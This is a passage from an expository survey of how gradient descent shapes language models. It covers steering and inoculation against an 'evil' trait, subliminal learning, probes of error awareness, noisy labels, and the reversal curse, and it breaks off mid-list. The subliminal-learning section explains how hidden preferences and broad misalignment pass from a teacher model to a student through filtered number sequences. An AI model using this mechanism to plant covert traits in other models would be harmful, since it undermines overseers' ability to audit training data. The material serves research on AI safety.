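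Preventative steering keeps a model from becoming evil by adding to its activation along the evil direction during training. Suppose the data calls for an activation of 1 along that direction and the model produces 0. Ordinary training pushes the activation up. If the researcher adds 2 from outside, the total is too high, so training pushes the model's own activation down. Once the researcher stops adding the 2, the model's activation is lower than when it started. The measurements fit this explanation. Ordinary training moved the model's activations 5.7 units towards the evil direction, while preventative steering left them 7.0 units further from it than before training.

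Inoculation removes most of the push towards the trait, whereas steering reverses it, so the two defences affect an already evil model differently. When Grant and colleagues continued to train such a model on the same data, steering lowered its evil score by 61 points compared with undefended training, and the three inoculation prompts lowered it by less than one.

Grant and colleagues tested whether this push causes the model to acquire the trait by altering the error signals during the backward pass. When they forced the component along the evil direction to point away from the trait, training for one pass on the evil data produced a score of 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they forced it to point towards the trait, training on even harmless data produced a score of 97.7, although the model's answers also became much less coherent. The same changes along a random direction had no effect.

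But they call the shift only part of the explanation, and their other results support this. Deleting the component along the evil direction, instead of reversing it, left the score at 89.6, so the model can evidently learn the trait from the data through other directions. Deleting the component did not change how well inoculation worked, and it weakened steering's protection without eliminating it. A larger shift also does not always protect better. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, inoculation shifted the gradient less than steering did but protected far better, with a score of 0.9 against 55.8 for steering.

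*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods as ways of "explaining away" a trait. If the prompt or the added activations already supply the trait, the weights don't need to supply it. If so, both methods should lower the loss on the evil data. Inoculation lowers it from 3.70 to 3.36, but steering at the strength in the table raises it to 3.97, about as much as adding a random direction of the same size does.

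The loss and gradient measurements are linked, because the derivative of the loss with respect to steering strength is the component of the gradient along the steering direction, summed over all tokens. The loss therefore reaches its minimum where this sum changes sign, which in the experiment was at a strength of about 0.75. Beyond that strength, the added activations are larger than what best fits the data, and training pushes against them. Explaining away describes inoculation well, but steering protected best when it went past the minimum, with scores falling from 63.3 at strength 1 to 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9.

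Neither defence is very selective. Grant and colleagues also trained the model on evil answers written in capital letters, to see whether it would still learn the harmless habit of using capitals. The model used capitals 99% of the time without a defence, 55% with inoculation and 51% with steering.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning shows that an internal state can change the update without an obvious connection to the trait. In the experiments described so far, the connection was obvious. For example, an instruction to speak Spanish affects the learning of Spanish. Those experiments alone might suggest that gradient descent takes account of what a representation means.

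Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 (*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, 2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction had no such effect.

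Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it broadly harmful. They then removed those with sinister associations, such as 666, from the numbers it generated. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers.

Two results count against the idea that the numbers contain a code for "owl" that a language model can read. When Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in the student's prompt instead of training the student on them, the numbers had no effect, even when the prompt included the whole dataset. The preference also rarely passed between different models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same initial weights.

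Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the starting point matters. Suppose that teacher and student begin with identical weights, and the teacher then changes its weights by a small amount d. Take any input, and write g for the gradient of the output on that input. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about g·d, the sum of the products of matching entries. If the student trains to copy the teacher's output, its update is proportional to (g·d) × g. The overlap between this update and the teacher's change is therefore proportional to

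(g·d) × (g·d) = (g·d)²

A square is never negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. If the teacher's change lowered some loss, a small enough step by the student lowers that loss too, except in the right-angle case. This holds even when the input is unrelated to what the teacher learned. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because their outputs then differ mainly for that reason.

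In the shared network from earlier in this section, for example, training the teacher on (1, 0) also lowered its output on (0, 1) from 4 to 3.96. A student with the original weights then trains only on (0, 1), with 3.96 as the target. After one step, its output on (1, 0) falls from 4 to 3.9984, towards the teacher's target for that input, which the student never saw. A student with separate hidden units starts with the same outputs, but after the same training its output on (1, 0) is still 4.

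The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes many, so Cloud and colleagues tested a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with 50 meaningless extra outputs added. The teacher learned to recognise digits with its ordinary outputs, and the student learned to copy only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student became good at recognising digits, provided it started from the teacher's initial weights. A student with different initial weights showed part of the effect if it was first trained to imitate the extra outputs the teacher gave before its own training.

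*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports a similar experiment that tracked the gradients throughout training. On 78% of steps, the student's gradient pointed in a direction that would improve digit recognition, but the average cosine was only 0.0075. Even a bias this slight can add up to a large change if it persists, and the student reached an average accuracy of 55%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

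### What passes from teacher to student

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias in language models. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in roughly the same direction on every prompt, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher produces. When the student trains on those numbers, its gradients have a small but consistent component along the same direction, so its activations gradually shift that way. This shift affects its answers to questions about animals.

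Blank and colleagues tested this account by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the shift from the teacher's activations but kept the instruction, the resulting numbers transmitted almost none of the preference. When they reversed the shift in a trained student, more than half of the student's new preference disappeared.

They also steered teachers along random directions that had no recognisable meaning, and students learned these too. The gradient moves the student toward any direction that helps it predict the teacher's output, whether or not that direction means anything to us. For four of the 16 animals, adding the direction to the original model's activations did not change its stated favourite, and none of these four preferences passed to the student.

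*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that subliminal learning depends heavily on how the student is trained. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. Subliminal learning was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between. For example, a preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

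The effect also depended on the prompt. One student was trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. It named the wolf 97.9% of the time when tested with the same prompt, but 0.9% of the time with a prompt that identified it as Qwen. The tangent kernel leads us to expect this kind of pattern, because what a network learns on one prompt carries over best to prompts that produce similar activations.

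Blank and colleagues likewise found that preferences did not transfer when they trained all the weights of three language models, though the underlying shift in activations sometimes transferred in a weaker form. They also needed an adaptive optimizer, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. Under plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients outweighed the small consistent component. Other researchers got the effect with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues report that they could not reproduce this result.

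These findings don't contradict the theorem, which gives the direction of a single small step but not its size. LoRA isn't essential in every network, since all the weights were trained in the digit classifiers. But the dramatic changes in language models seem to require particular training settings, so a model trained on another model's output may not inherit its preferences. The fine-tuning details for the OpenAI models in the original experiments are not public.

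Meaning can still influence which other traits the student acquires. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student often acquires traits related to the teacher's as well as the teacher's own, and that the differences between them grow as training continues. Related traits may have similar internal representations, so an update that strengthens one would partly strengthen the others.

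### A bottleneck at the output layer

An error has to pass backward through the output layer before it can reach any of these representations. A language model's last hidden layer might have 4,096 activations, while its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens or more. The error at the output has one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the output layer compresses these into 4,096 numbers before backpropagation continues.

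Part of the output error can be lost before it reaches a hidden activation. Suppose a model has one hidden activation and three tokens, with output weights 1, 0 and −1, and gives the tokens probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the second token is correct, the output error is (4/7, −5/7, 1/7). The error signal for the hidden activation is then 1 × 4/7 + 0 × (−5/7) − 1 × 1/7 = 3/7. The correct token's error is the largest in magnitude, but it adds nothing to this signal because its output weight is zero, which means the hidden activation can't change that token's logit.

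*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) measured this loss in five families of language models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The output layer removed 95–99% of the error's norm, or length. The surviving part is longer than the remaining 1–5%, because the lost and surviving parts are at right angles and their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. In the three-token example, the lost part has 94% of the original length and the surviving part has 33%. In the real models, the cosine between the full error and the surviving part was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

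Backpropagation still computes the gradient correctly. The missing part of the error describes changes to the logits that the layers below could not produce without a change in the output weights, and the output weights receive the full error. But Godey and Artzi found that, for changes to the logits of the same size, following the compressed error reduced the loss far less than following the full error.

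To see how this affects training, they built eight models with about 2 billion weights each. The models had identical hidden layers, but their output layers passed on between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The model with the widest output layer needed about a sixteenth as much text to reach the narrowest one's final loss. Part of this gap could arise because a narrow output layer also limits which predictions a model can express.

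Godey and Artzi invented a language, SpamLang, in which every sequence is one symbol repeated. A network of the kind they used can represent this rule for a vocabulary of any size. Their model learned the rule easily with 1,024 symbols, but with 131,072 it failed at every learning rate they tried. The comparison is imperfect because the total amount of text stayed the same, so each symbol appeared about 300 times in the larger vocabulary instead of about 40,000. Still, 300 examples should be plenty for learning to repeat a symbol.

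Godey and Artzi also tried three ways of reducing the bottleneck without redesigning the output layer, but all three made training slower. One added a penalty when the change in the logits deviated from the full error, and another sent errors backward through fixed random weights instead of the real ones.

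## If a network registers its own mistake, does the gradient use that?

The last of the five charges of blindness is that when a network's activations register that its answer is wrong, gradient descent does not use them as a diagnosis. They do affect the update, but so would the activations of a unit that counts commas. A network with one extra unit is enough to test the charge by hand, though the test matters only if real networks represent their own mistakes.

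### Reading mistakes from hidden states

Researchers look for such representations with probes. A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, that takes the activations of one layer at one token (a hidden state) and predicts something about the text. To build one for correctness, researchers collect a model's answers, mark each as right or wrong, and train the probe to tell them apart while keeping the model's weights fixed. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

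Orgad, Toker and colleagues found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that the signal varies greatly between tokens and is strongest at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Probes on those words scored between 0.83 and 0.95 for two models on trivia, mathematics and a test of what pronouns refer to. The best measure based only on output token probabilities scored between 0.53 and 0.89. Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some kinds of question that the model usually got wrong.

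Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, often reach several candidate answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on the models' activations to judge whether each candidate was correct, then stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe rated one highly enough. This reduced token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. The models had kept reasoning after reaching answers that their activations already indicated were correct.

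A model's activations can be a much better guide to whether its answer is right than the confidence it states. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) gave mathematics problems to Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model. It rated its confidence at 4.87 out of 5 on average when it was right and 4.55 when it was wrong. A probe on its hidden states separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.95. After only the first step of the reasoning, a probe reached 0.79, and a classifier using the text of that step reached 0.59. The text classifier relied on word frequencies, however, so a better one might have closed some of that gap.

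### What else a probe could be reading

A probe can score well without detecting mistakes. Models fail more often on hard problems, so a probe can predict errors from a representation of difficulty alone. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Qwen2.5-3B's wrong attempts had an average error score of 0.48 and its right ones 0.28, so the probe does detect something about the attempt itself. For a 14-billion-weight model the scores were nearly the same, at 0.50 and 0.45. Using the probe to choose among 12 attempts by the smaller model gave 62% accuracy, against 75% for a majority vote. A good part of the 0.95 probably comes from recognising hard problems.

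Two other studies from 2026 also found that hidden states added little to what could be predicted without them. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over prompt features such as the question's category. One reason to expect this, according to the paper, is that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and a model need not represent that relation. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* reports that adding hidden states to information already available in the output raised the AUROC by 0.0016 to 0.0596.

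Programming gives a stronger result. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe on the model's hidden state predicts whether a program will pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction from prompt length. The probe reads the hidden state before the model has written any code, so it must be forecasting success rather than recognising a mistake.

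Probes also transfer poorly between tasks. One that Zhang and colleagues trained on school mathematics scored 0.82 on school mathematics and 0.80 on harder mathematics, but only 0.56 on logic puzzles. Across ten datasets, Orgad and colleagues found that a probe moved to a new task rarely did better than the output probabilities, except where the two tasks needed similar skills. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's average hidden state on wrong answers from its average on right ones, separately for science questions, biology questions and questions that invite popular misconceptions. In two of the three models they compared, the resulting directions were almost at right angles to each other. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes early-layer probes that were trained on plain statements and then labelled almost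 all negated statements the wrong way round. So these models seem to have many separate signs of error, each tied to a kind of task, rather than one general sign.

### Signals that the model itself uses

The researcher trains the probe, so a successful probe doesn't show that any later part of the network uses the same information. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a model had picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates, a probe on the last layer could still recover the right one 74% of the time. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), deleting the directions that carried information about correctness changed only 1.5% of a model's predictions, though the paper acknowledges that the deletion may have missed the components that matter.

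Yuan and colleagues tried four ways to use the signal. Pushing activations away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points. Using the probe to choose among attempts did no better than picking at random for the larger of two models. Asking the model to try again made the results slightly worse, and copying in activations from a correct attempt often wrecked the output. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. The copying experiment only weakly supports this, because activations from one text may not fit into another, regardless of what they represent. Yuan and colleagues did not try training the model on the signal.

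The best candidate for a diagnosis that a model uses comes from *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, the probability the model had given to the answer's tokens predicted which ones it would reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while a probe on the line break just after the answer reached 0.96. When they corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the activations at the line break was enough to restore error detection.

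This signal is partly independent of the computation that produced the answer, and the model's later verdict depends on it. The verdict still misses two-thirds of the mistakes, but it shows that a network can register some of its own mistakes and act on this in context. The argument that gradient descent is blind depends on this. The next question is what a weight update does with such a signal.

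### A doubt unit worked by hand

Suppose we add a "doubt" unit to a network, and its activation is 1 when the network's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. The unit's only outgoing weight connects it to the output and starts at 0, so the unit registers every mistake but initially has no effect on the output.

As before, the loss is half the squared error, and the gradient on the outgoing weight is the unit's activation times the error at the output, averaged over the examples. The table shows this for four examples, two of which the network gets right.

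| Unit | Its activations | Errors at the output | Products | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, +1, +1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| Doubt | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, +1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0 |
| Signed doubt | 0, 0, +1, −1 | 0, 0, +1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 |

When both wrong answers are too high, the gradient is 0.5. One step at a learning rate of 1 takes the weight from 0 to −0.5, so doubt now lowers the output. The two errors shrink from 1 to 0.5, and the mean loss falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. The unit is inactive on the right answers, so they stay right. Lowering every output by 0.5 would have made them wrong and left a mean loss of 0.125.

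When one answer is too high and the other too low, the gradient is 0, although the unit marks every mistake just as accurately as before. Gradient descent isn't overlooking anything this weight could do. Any value other than 0 would improve one wrong answer and worsen the other by more, so the mean loss would rise. "This is wrong" is no help to a connection that can only raise or lower the output. If the unit also carries the sign of the error, the gradient returns to 0.5. (This needs an activation function that allows negative values, or two ReLU units, one for each sign.)

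Training therefore starts to use a unit when its activation rises and falls with the error signal. Detecting a mistake is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Suppose the last two questions are the only ones that contain the word "not", and another unit detects that word. In the first row its activations would also be 0, 0, 1, 1, its outgoing weight would get the same gradient of 0.5, and one step would change the loss by the same amount. The two units would have different effects only later, on new questions where their activations differ.

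In this example, the unit's activation is a diagnosis, since it carries the information that the answer is wrong. The gradient of 0.5 is a loss sensitivity, the rate at which the mean loss would change with the weight. Gradient descent uses this gradient to update the weight. The activation affects the gradient only as one factor in a product, and the other factor comes from the target.

### What training does to the unit itself

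Gradient descent also doesn't reliably make the unit better at detecting the mistake. The error signal that reaches the unit is the error at the output times the outgoing weight, so while that weight is 0, the unit's incoming weights get no gradient. *GradMax* (Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2022) accounts for this when adding new units to a network during training. It sets the incoming weights to zero, rather than the outgoing ones, and chooses outgoing weights that make the gradient on the incoming ones as large as possible. Few weights in a real network are exactly zero, but a unit with very small outgoing weights gets very small error signals, so training does hardly anything to maintain or improve its accuracy.

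Once the outgoing weight is −0.5, the incoming weights do receive a gradient, and its effect depends on the example:

- **The output is still 0.5 too high.** The error signal at the unit is 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25, so training raises the activation above 1. The unit's value starts to measure the size of the correction.
- **The unit fires on an answer that was right.** The connection pulls the output down to 0.5 below the target. The error signal is (−0.5) × (−0.5) = +0.25, and training lowers the activation. This removes a false alarm, so detection improves.
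- **The unit fires on an answer that was 1 too low.** The connection makes it 1.5 too low. The error signal is (−1.5) × (−0.5) = +0.75, and training lowers the activation, more strongly than for the false alarm.

In the last case, the unit correctly detected the mistake, but gradient descent trains it not to activate. Enough examples like this would turn the unit from a detector of mistakes into a detector of outputs that are too high, which is a more useful input to that weight.

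An older method does train units to track a network's mistakes. In *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, Fahlman and Lebiere start without hidden units and add them one at a time. Before connecting a new unit to the output, they adjust its incoming weights to maximise the covariance between its activation and the remaining error. They then freeze those weights and train the outgoing one, which takes the opposite sign to the covariance and so cancels part of the error. On a task of separating two interlocking spirals, this took about 1,700 passes through the data, while the best standard backpropagation result they cite took 20,000. Here the designers of the update rule decided that units should detect errors. However, the rule trains units to track the signed error, and the doubt unit in the second row of the table would have zero covariance with that.

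### Doubt that lowers confidence

Unsigned doubt can be useful in a language model because the model outputs probabilities, so doubt can lower its confidence. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives one a probability of 0.99, but that answer is correct only half the time when a doubt unit fires. The error on that answer's logit is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 when the answer is correct and 0.99 − 0 = 0.99 when it isn't, which averages 0.49. A connection that let the doubt unit lower this logit until the probability was 0.5 would reduce the average loss from 2.31 to 0.69.

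The connection has to weaken whichever answer is the favourite. An ordinary weight from the doubt unit to the logit for "Paris" can't do this, because it would push "Paris" down even when the favourite was "Rome". In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a route that does work, found in models of up to 7 billion weights. Units called entropy neurons add activity in directions that barely affect the logits. Just before the output layer, the network rescales its activations to a standard overall size, so a large component in one of these directions shrinks all the others. Every logit shrinks with them, which leaves the favourite the same but reduces its lead.

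Ordinary training produces these units, and theory suggests why. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise for other confidence levels. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove that if no simple adjustment to a model's predictions would lower the loss much, the model is close to calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, apply this to whole answers. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is 60% accurate, it could lower its loss by being a little less confident on them, and they argue that pretraining should make such easy improvements. This requires the model to be able to estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give a particular answer.

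Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove one of the three steps in this argument and partly support the other two. Their experiments fit the prediction. Models fresh from pretraining were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned at length first, presumably because they could not predict where the reasoning would lead. Further training with reinforcement learning also broke the calibration, and the theory does not guarantee calibration for models trained that way.

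So gradient descent does use some doubt, but only until the model's confidence matches its accuracy. In the two-answer example, once the model's probability has fallen to 0.5, the errors are −0.5 and +0.5, which average to 0. The unit still fires and half the answers are still wrong, but on average gradient descent no longer changes the unit's outgoing connection. The model still has to learn which of the two answers is correct, and the unit has no information about that.

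Doubt may also come too late in the text. The activations that Kumaran and colleagues studied are at the line break after the answer. In a language model, an activation can influence only the predictions at its own position and later ones, so the loss on the answer's tokens doesn't depend on these activations. Backpropagation can therefore strengthen the doubt only for helping to predict the text that follows, such as a correction. The same doubt can still help in context. When Gemma was given a second try, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

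### A confident model and a wrong label

A training example with a false label is the clearest case of a diagnosis that fails to direct the update. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, but the label names the other answer. The error on the right answer's logit is 0.99 − 0 = 0.99, so gradient descent pushes that logit down with a strength of 0.99. If the model had given each answer a probability of 0.5, the downward push would have been 0.5. With a correct label, the confident model would have received an upward push of just 0.01.

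The more the model's knowledge counts against a label, the more strongly gradient descent pushes the model's prediction toward that label. A person with the same knowledge might well suspect the label instead. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) makes the general point that a wrong label affects the gradient only through the difference between the predicted probability and the label.

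A language model may register that a training text is false while processing it. The false word becomes part of the input for the next prediction, and the activations there may well differ from those after a true word. But the loss on the false word depends only on activations at earlier positions, so the gradient of that loss doesn't use anything the network registers after reading the word.

A few wrong labels can therefore account for a large share of the gradient. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) added up the gradients from correctly and incorrectly labelled examples throughout training. With 1% of the labels wrong, the incorrect ones contributed almost as much as all the correct ones together. The arithmetic above gives a similar balance. If a model puts a probability of 0.99 on the right answer throughout, 99 correct labels push with a strength of 0.01 each and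 one wrong label pushes with 0.99, so both sides total 0.99.

These pushes have different effects because the correct labels share a pattern. In tangent kernel terms, an update on one correct example also helps the network fit other correct examples, while an update on a random wrong label mostly helps it fit that example alone. Networks therefore often learn the pattern first and memorise the wrong labels later, but not always. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that small networks fitted the wrong labels first when every training step used the whole dataset. The effect weakened or disappeared with small batches, where the push towards any particular wrong label was less steady.

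In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in language models. They looked for tokens in the training text to which the model gave a low probability while being confident about some other token. When they left the most extreme of these tokens out of the loss, the usual decline in general abilities during fine-tuning nearly vanished. They then multiplied each token's loss by a measure of the model's uncertainty. With this weighting, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model fine-tuned on mathematics lost 1.0 point on general tests instead of 4.6, with almost the same gain in mathematics.

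The answers in this training data were all correct, and many of the conflicts may have been about wording, as in the paper's example of a model that expects "ball" where the text has "truncated icosahedron". The weighting also has a drawback, because it protects a model that is confidently wrong from a correct label just as much as it protects one that is confidently right from a false label. Plain gradient descent can't distinguish these cases either, and trains the model toward the label in both.

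### Is recruitment already a use of the model's understanding?

A serious objection is that gradient descent already uses the model's understanding in the only way that matters. If a representation of doubt helps to lower the loss, training connects it to the output, and from then on it influences what the network does. On this view, requiring gradient descent to treat the diagnosis "as a diagnosis" adds nothing.

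Good evidence supports the objection. Entropy neurons and calibration are examples of doubt that training has put to use. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes another, a model trained with reinforcement learning on the Countdown number puzzle. The model learned to check candidate solutions in writing, and disabling as few as three attention heads, components that move information between tokens, could stop it from checking. Lee and colleagues found similar components in the model before reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training built on what was already there.

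The objection is right about the trained network, since gradient descent can make a network rely on accurate doubt. But the claim of blindness is about the update, and the labels determine whether an update makes the network use what it registers to correct mistakes or to create them. Suppose a unit registers that the network has excellent grounds for its answer, and it fires on the last two of the four examples. The network is right on both, but each target is 1 too low. The errors are therefore both +1, and the gradient on the unit's outgoing weight is 0.5, as in the first row of the table. After one step, the unit's firing lowers the network's answer, moving it away from the truth.

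When labels are mostly accurate, the difference between real mistakes and measured error rarely matters, because a unit that tracks real mistakes will also track the measured error. This is why the objection seems natural. But a unit can track real mistakes without tracking the measured error when the labels are wrong, when its doubt doesn't indicate whether a connection should be strengthened or weakened, or when the loss doesn't depend on what the network has registered.

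The last of these may be common. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. They scored how well the second reply predicted whether the first was correct, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate sensitivity. Five open-weight models scored between 0.04 and 0.64. They then fine-tuned the models with a reward that depended on both the correctness of the answer and the match between the two replies, and the scores rose to between 0.89 and 1.02. They used an evolution strategy because the reward depends on two separate runs of the model, and backpropagation has no path between them. The models also improved on invented facts they had learned beforehand, though they had never practised judging whether they knew those facts.

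## Why does training on a fact not teach what the model could infer from it?

A language model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" often can't answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?", though anyone who had read the sentence could. This failure is good evidence for the fourth charge of blindness, that gradient descent doesn't understand what a training example means.

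### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on facts about invented celebrities, then asked it to name the person who fit a description, for example "Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?" The model was right 96.7% of the time when the training sentences had put the description before the name, but never when they had put the name first. In that case, it gave the correct name no more probability than a random name.

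Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order, did not teach the model to reverse it. Adding other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such sentences are reversible, did not help either. Yet models easily make the inference when the sentence is in their prompt.

Berglund and colleagues saw a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because they did not know what GPT-4's training text contained. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, and that also training on the text backwards reduces it.

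### A table of word pairs

A very simple language model shows how this can happen. It predicts each word from the one before it, using a table with one score for each ordered pair of words. Its vocabulary is Ana, Ben and Cal, and every score starts at 0. Softmax turns each row into probabilities, so every word starts with a probability of 1/3.

The model now trains on "Ana Ben". The gradient for each score in the Ana row is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for Ben and 0 for the others.

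| Previous word | Gradient for Ana next | Gradient for Ben next | Gradient for Cal next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/3 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One step at a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of Ben after Ana from 0.33 to 0.58. The probability of Ana after Ben stays at 0.33, however often the model sees the sentence, because the loss depends only on the scores in the Ana row and the gradient for the Ben row is exactly zero. Training on a thousand other pairs in both orders would not change this, since each pair has its own entries. The tangent kernel between the two predictions is therefore zero.

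Gradient descent has not overlooked a better update here. No change to the Ben row could have lowered the loss on "Ana Ben".

### From the table to a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, have no such table. They represent words as vectors and use the same weights for all of them, so a lesson about one pair can affect another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, study a model between the two. Its score for word y after word x is xᵀΘy, where x and y are fixed vectors of length about 1 and the matrix Θ holds the weights. With a large vocabulary, an early training step on "x y" at learning rate η has roughly these effects:

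change in the score for y after x ≈ η

change in the score for x after y ≈ η × (x·y)²

If the cosine between the two vectors is 0.1, the reverse score rises by only a hundredth as much as the forward one. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the reverse score usually rises very little. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss on the reversed pair can stay high in this model while the training loss becomes as small as we like. They find the same asymmetry in one-layer transformers, under simplifying assumptions.

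Larger transformers can learn to reverse facts under some conditions. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave each person in an artificial world a single learned vector in place of a name. They trained standard transformers on facts in both directions for one group of people and in only one direction for another, then tested the second group's missing direction. The models usually ranked the right answer first or close to it. But when they gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy on reversals fell to 0.0%.

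One conjecture is that the model fails to bind its representations of a person into one concept, for two reasons. The first is that it represents the person inconsistently. Its lower layers form one representation of Ana when it reads her name, and its upper layers form another when it is about to produce it, but ordinary training does not reliably connect the two.

The other is entanglement between people with similar names. Suppose a and b are the representations of two people, and α and β are the hidden activations that produce them. If both people appear in a training step, a changes by

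−η(α·α) × ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) × ∂L/∂b

The last term is the change that training on a fact about the second person makes to the representation of the first. It grows with the overlap between the model's activations for the two people, which depends partly on how similar their names are.

Wang and Sun tested this by building a model that predicts the next concept's representation instead of its name. The model could reverse many facts, and adding a memory layer that kept similar names apart improved the model further. The memory layer did not help a standard transformer, so inconsistency seems to be the main obstacle. The solution relied on the researchers knowing where in the network each concept would appear.

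Changing the training data can help too. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on facts about invented couples. They added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", which don't reveal who is married to whom. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from about zero to about 50%. Accuracy was nearly 100% for one-token names but only 10% for three-token names. The plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. So the exact zero in the table does not apply to transformers, though they often come close to it.

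Some models train by filling in blanks, so their loss can depend on predicting the first name in a sentence from the words after it. These models suffer less from the reversal curse. When Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained them without ever blanking out that name, accuracy on reversals dropped to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test. In the models that succeeded, the internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, which suggests that the models had stored them as two separate facts.

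### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared two ways of giving facts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned it on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt, using a sample of the documents when the dataset was very large. They then checked whether the model gave the correct statement a higher probability than the incorrect alternatives. There were four main datasets:

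- **Celebrities:** the invented people from Berglund and colleagues.
- **Comparisons:** 100 statements about nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", which the model had to reverse.
- **Syllogisms:** 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon".
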